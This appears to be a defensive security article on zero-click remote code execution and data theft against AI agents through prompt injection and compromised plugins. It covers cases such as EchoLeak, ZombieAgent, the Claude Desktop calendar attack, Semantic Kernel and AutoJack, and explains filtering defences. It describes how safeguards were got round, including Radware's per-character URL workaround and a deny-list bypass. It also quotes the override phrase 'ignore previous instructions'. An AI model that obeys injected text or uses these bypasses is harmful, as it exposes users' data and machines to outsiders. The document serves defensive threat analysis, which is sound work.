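# Defending AI agents against zero-click remote code execution

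## What zero-click remote code execution means for an AI agent

Remote code execution is an attack in which an outsider runs their own code on a machine they do not control. Security researchers call it zero-click if it works without any action by the victim, such as opening an attachment, following a link or approving a request. The usual targets have been phones, browsers and servers, but now include AI agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on the results. Many agents can run commands on their owner's computer because the owner wants them to. An attacker who can influence what such an agent reads, or what goes into the tools it loads, may be able to run code on that computer without having to break into it first.

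### The agent and its tools

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to a program called the client. The client sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions such as reading a calendar, sending mail or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The model replies with an answer or a request to call one of the tools. If it requests a call, the client carries it out, adds the result to the text the model has already received, and sends everything back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

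So the model acts on the machine only through the client, which usually has the permissions of the person who started it. Developers also call the client a harness. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) cites a formula from the software company LangChain: agent = model + harness. Both the model and the harness can have security flaws.

Some tools ship with the client. Others come from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets separate programs offer tools to an agent. An MCP server may run on a remote machine or on the user's laptop. For each tool, the model receives a tool definition, which contains the tool's name, description and input format. The model normally chooses between tools based on these definitions, without reading the tools' code.

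A plugin is an installable package of tools, instructions or scripts. Products also use the words "skill" (typically a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts) and "extension". Anthropic's Claude Desktop Extensions, for instance, are zip archives that each hold an MCP server and a list of its functions, and they run with full privileges on the user's machine, according to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. Vaughan (2026), in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Anysphere and Vercel published a shared format, Agent Plugins 1.0, which bundles skills with the settings for MCP servers. Installing one plugin can therefore both add text that the model will treat as guidance and set up a program that the client will start.

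### Prompt injection

The user's request, the tool definitions and the body of an email the agent has fetched all reach the model as text. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as an instruction. It is called indirect prompt injection when an attacker plants the text in a web page, message or file rather than typing it into the chat. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) cites an early demonstration from 2023, in which Greshake and colleagues hid text in a web page and got a chatbot to override its system rules.

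They also explain why the problem has lasted. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone enters database commands in a field meant for a name or a date. A program can check that a date field contains a date, but free text has no fixed format to check against. "Please compile the project files" may be a colleague's ordinary request or the first line of an attack.

### What an agent changes

An iPhone exploit found in 2021 is a useful comparison. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, discovered it on a Saudi activist's phone and named it FORCEDENTRY. The attacker, using spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, sent files disguised as GIF images over iMessage. The phone processed them on arrival, as it did with any image. An integer overflow in the image-handling code then let the file corrupt the phone's memory, which allowed the attacker to run code. The owner did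 not have to open the message or even notice it.

FORCEDENTRY required a device that processes a stranger's input automatically and a memory error that lets that input run as code. An agent that reads mail also processes strangers' input automatically, and if it can also run shell commands, the attack doesn't need a memory error. When a message arrives, the model can mistake a sentence in it for an instruction and request a shell call. The client then runs the command because shell calls are permitted. Nobody has stolen a password or corrupted any memory. Each piece of software has worked normally, and a monitoring system would record an authorised program using an authorised function.

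In describing NomShub, a chain of flaws in an AI code editor, the security company Straiker said that for an agent that can execute shell commands, "a successful prompt injection becomes equivalent to remote code execution" (Underhill (2026), *NomShub Vulnerability Chain Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Coding Tools*). The ability to execute shell commands matters because an attacker can hijack an agent that only reads calendars and drafts replies just as thoroughly and still be unable to run code.

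(The abbreviation is a trap here. Zenity Labs' *AI Agents & 0-Click Exploits* has "~RCE" for "Remote Copilot Execution", which means control over what an assistant does. That may or may not include running code.)

### The content path and the tool path

An outsider can get code to run by two paths. On the content path, injected text makes the agent misuse a legitimate tool, as in the shell example above. On the tool path, the tool itself is harmful, either because its author built it that way or because somebody replaced or altered it later.

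Which defences can work depends on the path. On the content path, the tool's code is exactly what its publisher released, so checking it for tampering finds nothing. On the tool path, there may be no injected text for a message filter to inspect, because malicious code in a plugin can run when the client installs, starts or updates it, before the model reads anything. A tampered tool definition, which the model reads as text, can also deliver a prompt injection. This case belongs to the tool path because the attacker changed the tool.

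Tool integrity is easy to confuse with behavioural conformity. Integrity means that the tool that runs is the exact one somebody reviewed, from the provider they expected. The usual way to ensure this is a pin, which is a recorded version identifier or hash (a short fingerprint computed from the code) that the installed tool must match. Behavioural conformity means that the tool does only what it declares. A tool with integrity can still copy the user's files to a stranger if the reviewer missed that part of the code.

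### What counts as a click

Researchers use "zero-click" for agents in at least two ways, which differ in whether the user may have asked the agent for something.

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, uses the wider sense. On 3 March 2026 Zenity (2026) announced PleaseFix, its name for a family of vulnerabilities in browsers with a built-in agent, including Perplexity's Comet. In one attack, somebody sends the victim a calendar invitation that contains injected instructions. Zenity Labs' technical account, *PerplexedBrowser*, calls this attack zero-click, but also says that it begins once the user asks Comet to accept the meeting. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* likewise describes the user asking for a routine task, then immediately claims that the attack requires no prompts or user interaction.

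LayerX, a browser security company, uses "zero-click" in the same way. It applies the term "zero-click remote code execution" to its attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, which starts when the user asks Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it".

Plugin4Shell, a finding by the plugin security research company AIR, meets a stricter standard for "zero-click" because nobody has to ask the agent for anything. It concerns plugins that change despite being pinned, and AIR's researchers call it zero-click because plugins update automatically in the background. *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes them as saying that "the swap reaches already-installed plugins with no user action." This is more a difference in usage than a disagreement, since AIR explains why the term fits its own finding and does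 not deny it to others.

There is a case for using "zero-click" in the strict sense. The arrival of a file was enough to trigger FORCEDENTRY, whereas an agent that waits for requests is open to attack only when somebody uses it. The request must also lead the agent to the planted text, which can be an obstacle. When Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot by email, it wrote one long message covering many common office subjects so that Copilot would retrieve part of it for many different questions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes this as a way to raise a retrieval rate that would otherwise have been poor.

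Official practice supports the wider sense. The vulnerability record for that same attack includes scores on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10 that accounts for whether a user must take part. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Both recorded that it needs no user interaction, although someone has to ask Copilot a question before anything happens.

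The wider sense is also more useful to a defender. Security training can teach people not to open strange attachments, but it cannot teach them not to ask their assistant to summarise their mail, since that is what the assistant is for. From here on, an attack is zero-click if it succeeds without the victim taking or approving any step specific to it. A routine request does not count as a click, because the user would have made it anyway.

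Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. The security vendor Cymulate counts an attack as zero-click when simply opening a project triggers it. But if the attacker lured a developer into opening a malicious repository (a shared folder of source code), as in NomShub, the attack is not zero-click, because opening the repository was a step specific to the attack. The attack does count as zero-click if the developer opened the repository for their own reasons. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, built an exploit against two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that places the attacker's text in a third-party library. To trigger remote code execution, a user only has to ask the agent to assess the library's code. Companies advertise this kind of review as a use for such agents, so a user who chose the library independently has done nothing unusual.

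Plugins raise a similar difficulty. If an attacker takes over a plugin after people have installed it, the attack requires no action from the victims. If the attacker wrote the plugin and waited for people to adopt it, installing it was arguably a click, even if it happened months before the attack and after a proper review. The later malicious update requires no further action, so it is reasonable to call that stage zero-click as long as one mentions the earlier install.

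### Attacks that need one click

Whether an attack is zero-click or one-click depends on the setting as well as the flaw. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* concerns coding agents that ask whether the user trusts a newly copied repository. One keypress on that dialog lets the repository run code outside any sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach). On servers that build and test software automatically, no user is present, and the same flaw works without a keypress.

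Approval prompts have the same effect on the content path. If the client shows a command and the user approves it, the user has approved a step of the attack. If the user has switched approvals off, the same injection is zero-click. Gore configured both commercial agents in his tests to allow all actions by default, which he considers a realistic baseline for organisations that have not yet added security controls. An assessor therefore learns little from a vendor's statement that its agent "asks before running commands" until they know how people in their own organisation have set it.

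### Zero-click data theft

Much of the publicity about zero-click attacks on AI products concerns data theft, in which none of the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine. EchoLeak, the Copilot attack just mentioned, is the best documented example. Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieves relevant mail and documents before answering a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Aim Labs sent an email with instructions that seemed meant for the human recipient, and Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions. It put the most sensitive details it could find into a web address on the attacker's server.

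The researchers removed the click from the attack in stages. In the first version, the address appeared as a link that the employee had to click. The researchers then had Copilot present the address as an image, which a browser loads automatically. Microsoft's page loaded images only from approved domains, so the researchers looked for an approved service that would pass the request on. A SharePoint feature did, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did so without any action from the victim. The prompt injection stayed much the same throughout, and ordinary web features around the model made the click unnecessary.

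Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production AI system, but the people who took the data were researchers. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. EchoLeak shows that the attack was possible against a defended commercial product, but not how often criminals carry out such attacks.

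*ZombieAgent*, from the security company Radware, describes an attack on ChatGPT, which can connect to services such as Gmail. In the zero-click version, the attacker sends the user an email containing instructions. When the user later asks ChatGPT for anything to do with Gmail, ChatGPT reads the email and sends private data out through OpenAI's own servers. In the one-click version, the user gives ChatGPT a file that contains the instructions. Radware draws the same distinction as the one adopted above, since reading the inbox is routine, while passing on the attacker's file is a step the attack depends on.

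OpenAI had already tried to close this channel by forbidding ChatGPT to add anything to a web address. Radware got round the rule by supplying a ready-made address for each character, so that the order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the data. The attacker could also use a shared file to plant standing instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which made every later conversation leak. Radware told OpenAI that one variant had an attack success rate (the share of test attempts that reach the attacker's goal) of 100%, but did not say how many attempts it had made. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

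The two PleaseFix attacks on Comet, as Zenity reported them, are also not remote code execution. One read files from the victim's disk and sent them out. The other steered the agent through a password manager to steal stored credentials or take over the account. Reading local files gives the attacker more access to the victim's machine than EchoLeak did, and stolen credentials may let the attacker run code somewhere later. Perplexity fixed the underlying browser behaviour before Zenity published.

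Data theft and code execution have different preconditions, so a defence against one can fail to stop the other. Commenting on EchoLeak, the programmer Simon Willison repeated his "lethal trifecta" rule: data theft becomes possible when a system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out (Willison's weblog post on Ravia's article). Removing any one of these should prevent the theft. Code execution on the content path needs only malicious text and a tool that can run code. A coding agent on a machine with no private files and no outgoing connection is a poor target for data theft, but an attacker's instructions could still make it delete or alter anything it can write to.

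### Where OWASP places these attacks

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Two of its categories directly concern remote code execution. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) as agents generating or running unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) covers compromised tools, prompts, plugins or other agents that alter behaviour or expose data. OWASP (2025) gives an attack on AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, as an example of unexpected code execution. It lists EchoLeak under Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), which fits because that attack redirected the assistant without running any code.

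An attack can fall under both categories, because ASI04 describes a way in and ASI05 describes an outcome. One example is a malicious plugin that runs an attacker's program. An email that gets an agent to run a shell command starts as goal hijack and ends as unexpected code execution, without involving the supply chain. Gore accordingly lists different controls for each category. For supply-chain risk, he lists restrictions on which tools the agent may use, skill scanning and content filtering. For unexpected code execution, he lists only a sandbox enforced by the operating system, because he assumes the malicious text has already reached the model.

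## Finding the paths from outside content to running code

An agent's exposure to zero-click remote code execution depends on its inputs and tools, so a defender has to trace each route from outside content to running code. This requires listing what the agent reads, who can write to each source, which tools can run code or change configuration, and what starts the agent when nobody is present. A path exists wherever outsider-written content can lead to code execution, the agent starts without a person, and nothing along the way stops the attack.

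### Making the four lists

The search starts with everything that reaches the model as text. This includes mail, web pages and shared documents and, less obviously, tool results, tool definitions, stored memory and error messages. Coding agents also read a lot of text written by other people. *AgentLens* (2026), an audit of the source code of five agents, lists a vulnerability in Roo-Code, a coding agent, that an attacker could reach through HTML comments in a project's README file. A person viewing the formatted file would not see them. Another of the five agents imported Python modules from the project folder without isolating them, so a file can provide a path to running code even if the model never reads it.

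Each source should be listed with the least trusted person who can put something there, who is often someone the owner hadn't considered. When a developer asks a coding agent to deal with an issue (a bug report or request) on GitHub, the agent also fetches the comments. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that requires only the ability to post such comments. The attacker's text tampers with the information the agent uses to tell who wrote what, and suggests a command that appears to resolve the issue. The researchers confirmed that this led to code execution with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. For a public project, the entry beside "GitHub issues" should therefore be "anyone who can comment", even if only the company's own developers use the agent.

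The list of tools needs more care, because a tool's name may reveal little about what it can do. Shells and code interpreters go on it, as does any tool that can install a plugin, edit the client's settings or write a file where the computer will later run it. Restricted shells belong there too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM researchers' 2025 tests of two proprietary agent products. One was a GitHub assistant whose terminal tool accepted only approved commands. Two of these, the file utilities `sed` and `find`, have little-known features that run other commands. Anyone who could open an issue could use those features to run code on the machines hosting the assistant.

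That attack did need a repository owner to tag the issue for the assistant to process. The development team had told the researchers that tagging an issue meant consenting to everything the agent then did. But the attacker could hide instructions in the issue's formatting, so that the agent read them while the owner saw only a harmless report. Tagging issues was also the normal way to use the product. The attack is therefore zero-click under the definition adopted earlier.

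*Agent Audit* (2026) presents an open-source scanner that can help with the tool list. It analyses an agent's code together with the configuration files for its MCP servers.

The last list covers triggers, such as timers, incoming messages, automated builds and background updates. It should also include any trigger that is supposed to require a person but does not enforce this. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found one in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check whether a person had made the click. Another browser extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's mail. The demonstration did not run code on the computer, but a defender would have been wrong to list that trigger as requiring a click from the user.

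A defender can join the lists by tracing text from each source towards each tool. A trust boundary is any point where a system takes in something it does not control. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking three questions at each one: what data can an attacker send across, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two? If that component is only the model, the boundary has no real protection, because the model can mistake an attacker's text for an instruction.

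### The calendar event in Claude Desktop Extensions

LayerX's calendar attack used two extensions that each worked as intended. One read Google Calendar, and the other, Desktop Commander, could run code on the user's computer. The attack started from a calendar event with instructions written in it.

The client did not stop calendar text from reaching Desktop Commander. Claude chose which extensions to use and in what order, and treated the user's vague request to "take care of" recent events as enough reason to run what the event contained. Roy Paz of LayerX, in an account published by Akamai since it bought the company, argues that calendar data should never pass to such a tool unless the user has explicitly consented at least once. A user might sensibly keep a schedule of automated jobs in a calendar, but is unlikely to want everyone who can send them a meeting invitation to be able to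 add jobs to it.

LayerX gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10 and said it affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. Paz assigned the score himself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The score applies to users who have both a source that outsiders can write to and a tool that runs code. Someone with only the calendar extension does not have this path.

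Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model". It reasoned that Claude Desktop's MCP integration is a local development tool, and that users choose which servers to run and what permissions to give them. A spokesperson added that the target must have installed the tools intentionally and "granted permission to run them without prompts". This qualifies Paz's statement that the attack needs no confirmation prompt but doesn't contradict it, because the user gave the permission in advance and for other purposes.

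Anthropic did patch other flaws in the same product. BeyondMachines describes command-injection bugs in Claude Desktop extensions, where an extension passed a web address into a script without making it safe first. An ordinary question could trigger the attack if a search result led to a malicious page. The harm to the user would have been much the same, but those bugs were in an extension's code, whereas the calendar attack combined two sound extensions. Anthropic also declined to change MCP itself after the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official development kits allowed code execution. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*.

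Anthropic's position is defensible as an account of who configured what, but it means that a user can install every patch and still have a path from outside content to running code. Users can check whether one client has both a tool that reads outside content and a tool that runs code, and whether the tool that runs code requires approval first.

### Microsoft's findings in Semantic Kernel

On 7 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) published details of two critical vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. SecureW2's *The May 2026 AI Agent Framework RCE Wave* gives their CVSS score as 9.9. Exploiting either one began with prompt injection, so any outside text that the application passed to the model could be the entry point.

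One of them, CVE-2026-26030, let an attacker run code through an ordinary search. Microsoft's researchers built a sample hotel-finding agent with a search tool that took a city name. To filter the results, the framework inserted the city name into a line of Python and executed that line. An attacker who could influence the model's input could make the model supply a city name that contained code.

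The framework's developers had anticipated this and added a check that rejected a list of dangerous names. The researchers bypassed it with names that were not on the list, and opened the Calculator program on the host machine as a harmless demonstration. The framework had not kept values supplied by the model separate from the code it executed. The repaired version permits only a short list of safe operations, such as comparisons, and blocks known ways of reaching the rest of Python. The flaw affected versions of the Python package before 1.39.4, in agents whose search tool used the in-memory store with its default filter.

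The other vulnerability, CVE-2026-25592, was in the .NET version and let an attacker escape a sandbox. Semantic Kernel could run Python in an isolated cloud session, and a helper function copied files from that session to the machine hosting the agent. The function accepted any destination, and a developer had accidentally marked it as a tool for the model. An injected prompt could therefore have the agent write a script in the session and copy it to the host's Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time somebody signed in.

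Microsoft fixed this by removing the mark, so the model can no longer see the function, and by adding a check on destinations for developers who call the function themselves. Versions before 1.71.0 are vulnerable. The sandbox confined the code that ran inside it, but the failure was in the tool that moved files out, so file-writing tools belong on the list of tools that can run code.

Microsoft showed that a single prompt was enough to trigger remote code execution. These flaws allow zero-click attacks when the application also gives the model outside material, such as guests' reviews in a hotel agent. An attack that needs the user to type the prompt is not zero-click. Microsoft attributed the flaws to the design of the tools, not the model, and advised developers to treat every tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled.

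Upgrading fixes both flaws but does not show whether anyone exploited them beforehand. For the Python flaw, Microsoft recommends checking the host's records from the whole period when a vulnerable version was installed for unexpected programs or outgoing connections started by the agent's process. Even a short period can matter. SecureW2 cites a decoy server, run by the security company Sysdig, that recorded a scan for a flaw in another agent framework, PraisonAI, 3 hours and 44 minutes after the flaw was disclosed. SecureW2 describes that flaw as "exploited in under four hours", but the scan shows only that someone was looking for it.

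### AutoJack

An attacker can also use an agent to run code without the model requesting a harmful call. Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack, a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, a prototype interface for building multi-agent systems. When an agent opened a web page in its browser, a script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio, which was running on the same computer, and made it start a program. The model did not have to follow any instructions after the page opened.

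AutoGen Studio accepted connections only from localhost, the name a computer uses for itself, on the assumption that anything on the same machine was safe. Microsoft says that this keeps out a malicious site that a person opens in their own browser, but not a page that an agent's browser opens on the same machine. Two other weaknesses let such a page run code. The login check skipped the addresses used for MCP because its developers expected the MCP component to do its own checking, which it did not, so those addresses required no login even when login was turned on. AutoGen Studio also took the command to run directly from the connection request and had no list of permitted programs.

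The attacker's program ran with the permissions of the account running AutoGen Studio, which in Microsoft's test was the developer's own. Attackers could also reach a comparable 2025 flaw in Anthropic's MCP Inspector through a browser, and Datadog Security Labs reports a CVSS severity score of 9.4 for it.

In Microsoft's demonstration, the Calculator opened after a user gave a summarising agent the attacker's web address. That is a one-click attack if the attacker gave the user that address. Microsoft also suggests that an attacker could leave a comment on a legitimate news site. If that comment sends an agent to the malicious page during a routine task, the attack is zero-click.

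The maintainers fixed the code by keeping the command on the server, so that a connection request can no longer supply it, and by sending MCP connections through the normal login check. Microsoft said that the vulnerable component had never been part of a release on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, but The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-release builds from PyPI and found it in both. The standard installer ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so an ordinary installation was safe. When The Hacker News published, PyPI had no patched build, so users who had installed a pre-release had to get the corrected code from GitHub. Neither account reports any real attacks.

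AutoJack adds a path that a list of the agent's tools would miss. The agent's browser could reach AutoGen Studio's MCP connection, so the agent did not have to call it as a tool. If an agent can open web pages, the list should include every service on its machine that can start a program, and the defender should check whether each one requires a login.

### Where studies have found such flaws

Published attacks tend to be the striking ones, so they are a poor guide to where flaws usually lie. Several groups have counted recorded vulnerabilities instead. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong et al., 2026) covers 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers reviewed them and found that only 41 needed a language model to take part in the attack. In 20 of these, software executed code or an expression that the model had generated,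 as in the hotel search. Seven involved database queries written by the model, seven involved its choice of tools or the arguments it gave them, and the other seven lay in how software displayed or interpreted the model's output.

The 41 cases were rare but serious, with 51.2% rated critical. They may be an undercount, since the researchers left out cases with too little evidence. A database of software flaws may also omit attacks like the calendar attack, where each component works as designed and the vendor does not accept that anything needs fixing.

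A smaller study, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), examined 295 security advisories published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. It found no new kind of coding mistake. The most common mistakes were familiar, such as letting outside data become part of a command or loading stored objects without checking them.

They then sorted a random sample of 100 advisories using an OWASP list of risks for language-model applications, allowing more than one label for each. Supply chain risks applied to 44%, excessive agency (giving a model too much autonomy or too many permissions) to 20% and prompt injection to 18%. Advisories mostly record flaws in legitimate packages, so the supply chain figure is not the share that involved a malicious tool. It does suggest that a defender should list the software the agent depends on as well as the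 tools the model can see.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 of its security advisories, published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. Of these, 12 were rated critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The largest group, 77, were authorisation flaws, which let someone do something they had no right to do. There were also 31 cases of path traversal, in which a crafted file name leads outside the permitted folder, and 30 of command injection.

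Two other studies of OpenClaw reached similar conclusions. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) drew on Reddit discussions and GitHub issues and identified 521 instances of 59 types of weakness. The main groups were access-control failures, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorted 470 of the project's advisories by the part of the system they affected and the technique an attacker would use. All three studies draw on the same project's security reports, so their agreement shouldn't count as three separate findings about agents in general.

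Academic research has focused mostly on what goes into the model. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that about two thirds dealt with these inputs, including prompt injection. Only 4.7% dealt with the point where the agent acts, including tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape. A defender who followed this literature would spend most of their time on inputs and little on the code that carries out the model's requests.

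Automated scanners can help search that code. Zhang and colleagues tested two widely used scanners, Semgrep Pro and CodeQL, on 217 OpenClaw advisories that they had not used when writing their own rules. Semgrep Pro detected 21.7% and CodeQL 13.8%. With the researchers' rules for agents added, Semgrep Pro detected 66.8% and CodeQL 75.1%. The measure was generous, since it counted any warning in a file changed by the eventual fix as a detection. When the researchers ran the improved scanners on a current version of OpenClaw and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, only six were real. Scanners can suggest where to look, but someone who knows the agent still has to decide whether an outsider can reach the flagged code.

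### An example: the office assistant

Suppose a small company has an AI assistant for its front office. Every 15 minutes the assistant checks a shared mailbox and calendar, answers routine requests and files any new documents. A document converter, which is a plugin from another firm, turns attachments into text for the model and updates itself. The assistant also uses a shell tool to rename and move files, and nobody approves its commands because it works through the night. Everything runs on one office server, under an account that can read and change the company's shared files. Each part of this arrangement is ordinary.

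Anyone who knows the company's address can send email to the mailbox and add events to the calendar, which accepts invitations automatically. A trusted customer may forward an attachment that somebody else wrote. The converter's publisher, or anyone who breaks into the publisher's account, controls both the converter's code and its tool definition. Two triggers, the 15-minute check and the converter's updater, run without anyone starting them. Joining these lists gives six paths.

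| Path | Who can start it | Trigger | How code comes to run | Missing boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail (content path) | Anyone with the address | 15-minute check | The model follows instructions in a message and requests a shell command | Nothing keeps mail text from steering the shell tool |
| Calendar (content path) | Anyone who can send an invitation | 15-minute check | The model follows instructions in an event and requests a shell command | Nothing keeps event text from steering the shell tool |
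| Attachment (content path) | The author of any document that reaches the mailbox | 15-minute check | The converter extracts text the staff may not see, and the model follows it | The model receives the converted text with no limit on what it can set off |
| Converter update (tool path) | The publisher, or an intruder in its account | Background update | The new version runs its own code on the server | Nothing compares the new version with the one the company reviewed |
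| Converter definition (tool path) | The publisher, or an intruder in its account | First check after an update | The altered definition tells the model to use the shell tool | Nobody reviews changes to the definition |
| Converter bug (ordinary software flaw) | The author of any document that reaches the mailbox | 15-minute check | A malformed file makes the converter run code, as FORCEDENTRY did on the iPhone | The converter has all the permissions of the assistant's account |

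The converter bug doesn't fit either of the two main kinds of path, since the converter is legitimate and the model doesn't have to follow injected text. The table includes it because ordinary flaws made up so much of what the studies found.

As the table shows, the company could close the mail, calendar, attachment and definition paths by removing the shell tool, provided that no other tool could run code. The update and bug paths would remain, because the converter is a program running on the server. Turning off automatic updates would delay a malicious version but leave any bug in the old version unfixed.

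The table also goes out of date. If the company later let the assistant browse the web, every page the assistant might open would become a source, and every unprotected service on the server would become a possible route to running code. An attacker who succeeded once could make similar changes through the shell, such as by installing another plugin or editing the assistant's settings. The company should update the table after each change to the assistant and check the server's actual configuration against the one it expects.

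## What input filtering stops and what it misses

Four of the office assistant's six paths depend on the model following text that an outsider wrote. Without changing the assistant's tools or permissions, the company could try to catch that text before the model reads it, or try to get the model to ignore it. People tend to call both approaches filtering, although the second lets the text through and only tries to change how the model treats it.

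### How the methods work

The simplest filter blocks any message that contains a phrase on a list, such as "ignore previous instructions". Pattern rules like this run quickly, give the same answer every time and let an administrator see why a message was blocked. They can also strip out text that a person wouldn't see, such as the HTML comments in the Roo-Code case. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against such deny-lists in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

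A classifier replaces the list with a model trained on examples. Developers usually start from BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, and train it on ordinary text mixed with known injections. The classifier scores each message, and the client blocks anything above a threshold. It can catch rewordings that a list would miss if they resemble the training examples. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate mail.

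An operator can also have a second language model judge the text. The plainest version asks that model whether a message contains instructions aimed at an AI. Data Sentinel, a research system, uses a trap instead. It tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore whatever follows, then adds the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it, so Data Sentinel flags the message. Any judge of this kind has to read the attacker's text, which gives the attacker a chance to fool the judge as well as the agent. (Some systems have a model judge the agent's proposed tool calls instead, which is a limit on execution rather than an input filter.)

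Delimiters and warnings change the text around a message but not the message itself. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside content. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content, so that the model is less likely to lose track of it. Developers can also warn the model that emails or tool results may contain malicious instructions. None of these methods blocks malicious instructions, so the outcome still depends on how the model responds to them.

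Finally, a developer can train the model to ignore injected instructions. The training material contains planted instructions, and the model learns to carry on with the user's task. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, an internal model that it trains to attack its other models. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the two sides learn together, with GPT-Red rewarded for making a defending model fail and the defender rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. An operator can benefit from this training by choosing a model that has had it.

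### The case for filtering

Filters are cheap, need no redesign of the agent and stop many known attacks. An attacker who sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies cannot tailor it to each company's defences, so a filter that recognises older attacks is useful. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks with injections planted in the material. The benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The researchers went on to break every defence they tried, but they still recommend detectors as one part of a broader defence because detectors block some unsophisticated attacks.

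More evidence comes from system cards, the safety test reports that developers publish with new models. In May 2026, Anthropic reported its tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent. According to VentureBeat, 31.5% of injection attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reported no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

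The security company Gray Swan runs a more general test that gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. Attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives attack success rates for other companies' models, including 16.5% for Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that covers newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that 15 attacks were enough to compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models did nearly as well as Google's. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones. A company that hosts its own model to keep its data private may therefore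 give up most of the resistance of the best models.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows why these results need careful reading. OpenAI said the model failed one-sixth as often as its predecessor on the company's hardest test of direct injection, where the attacker's text goes straight into the prompt. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) adds that it failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct attacks and refused legitimate requests no more often than before. Yet the Gray Swan figures that Schneier gives show only a small improvement over GPT-5.5, from 20.8% to 20.0%.

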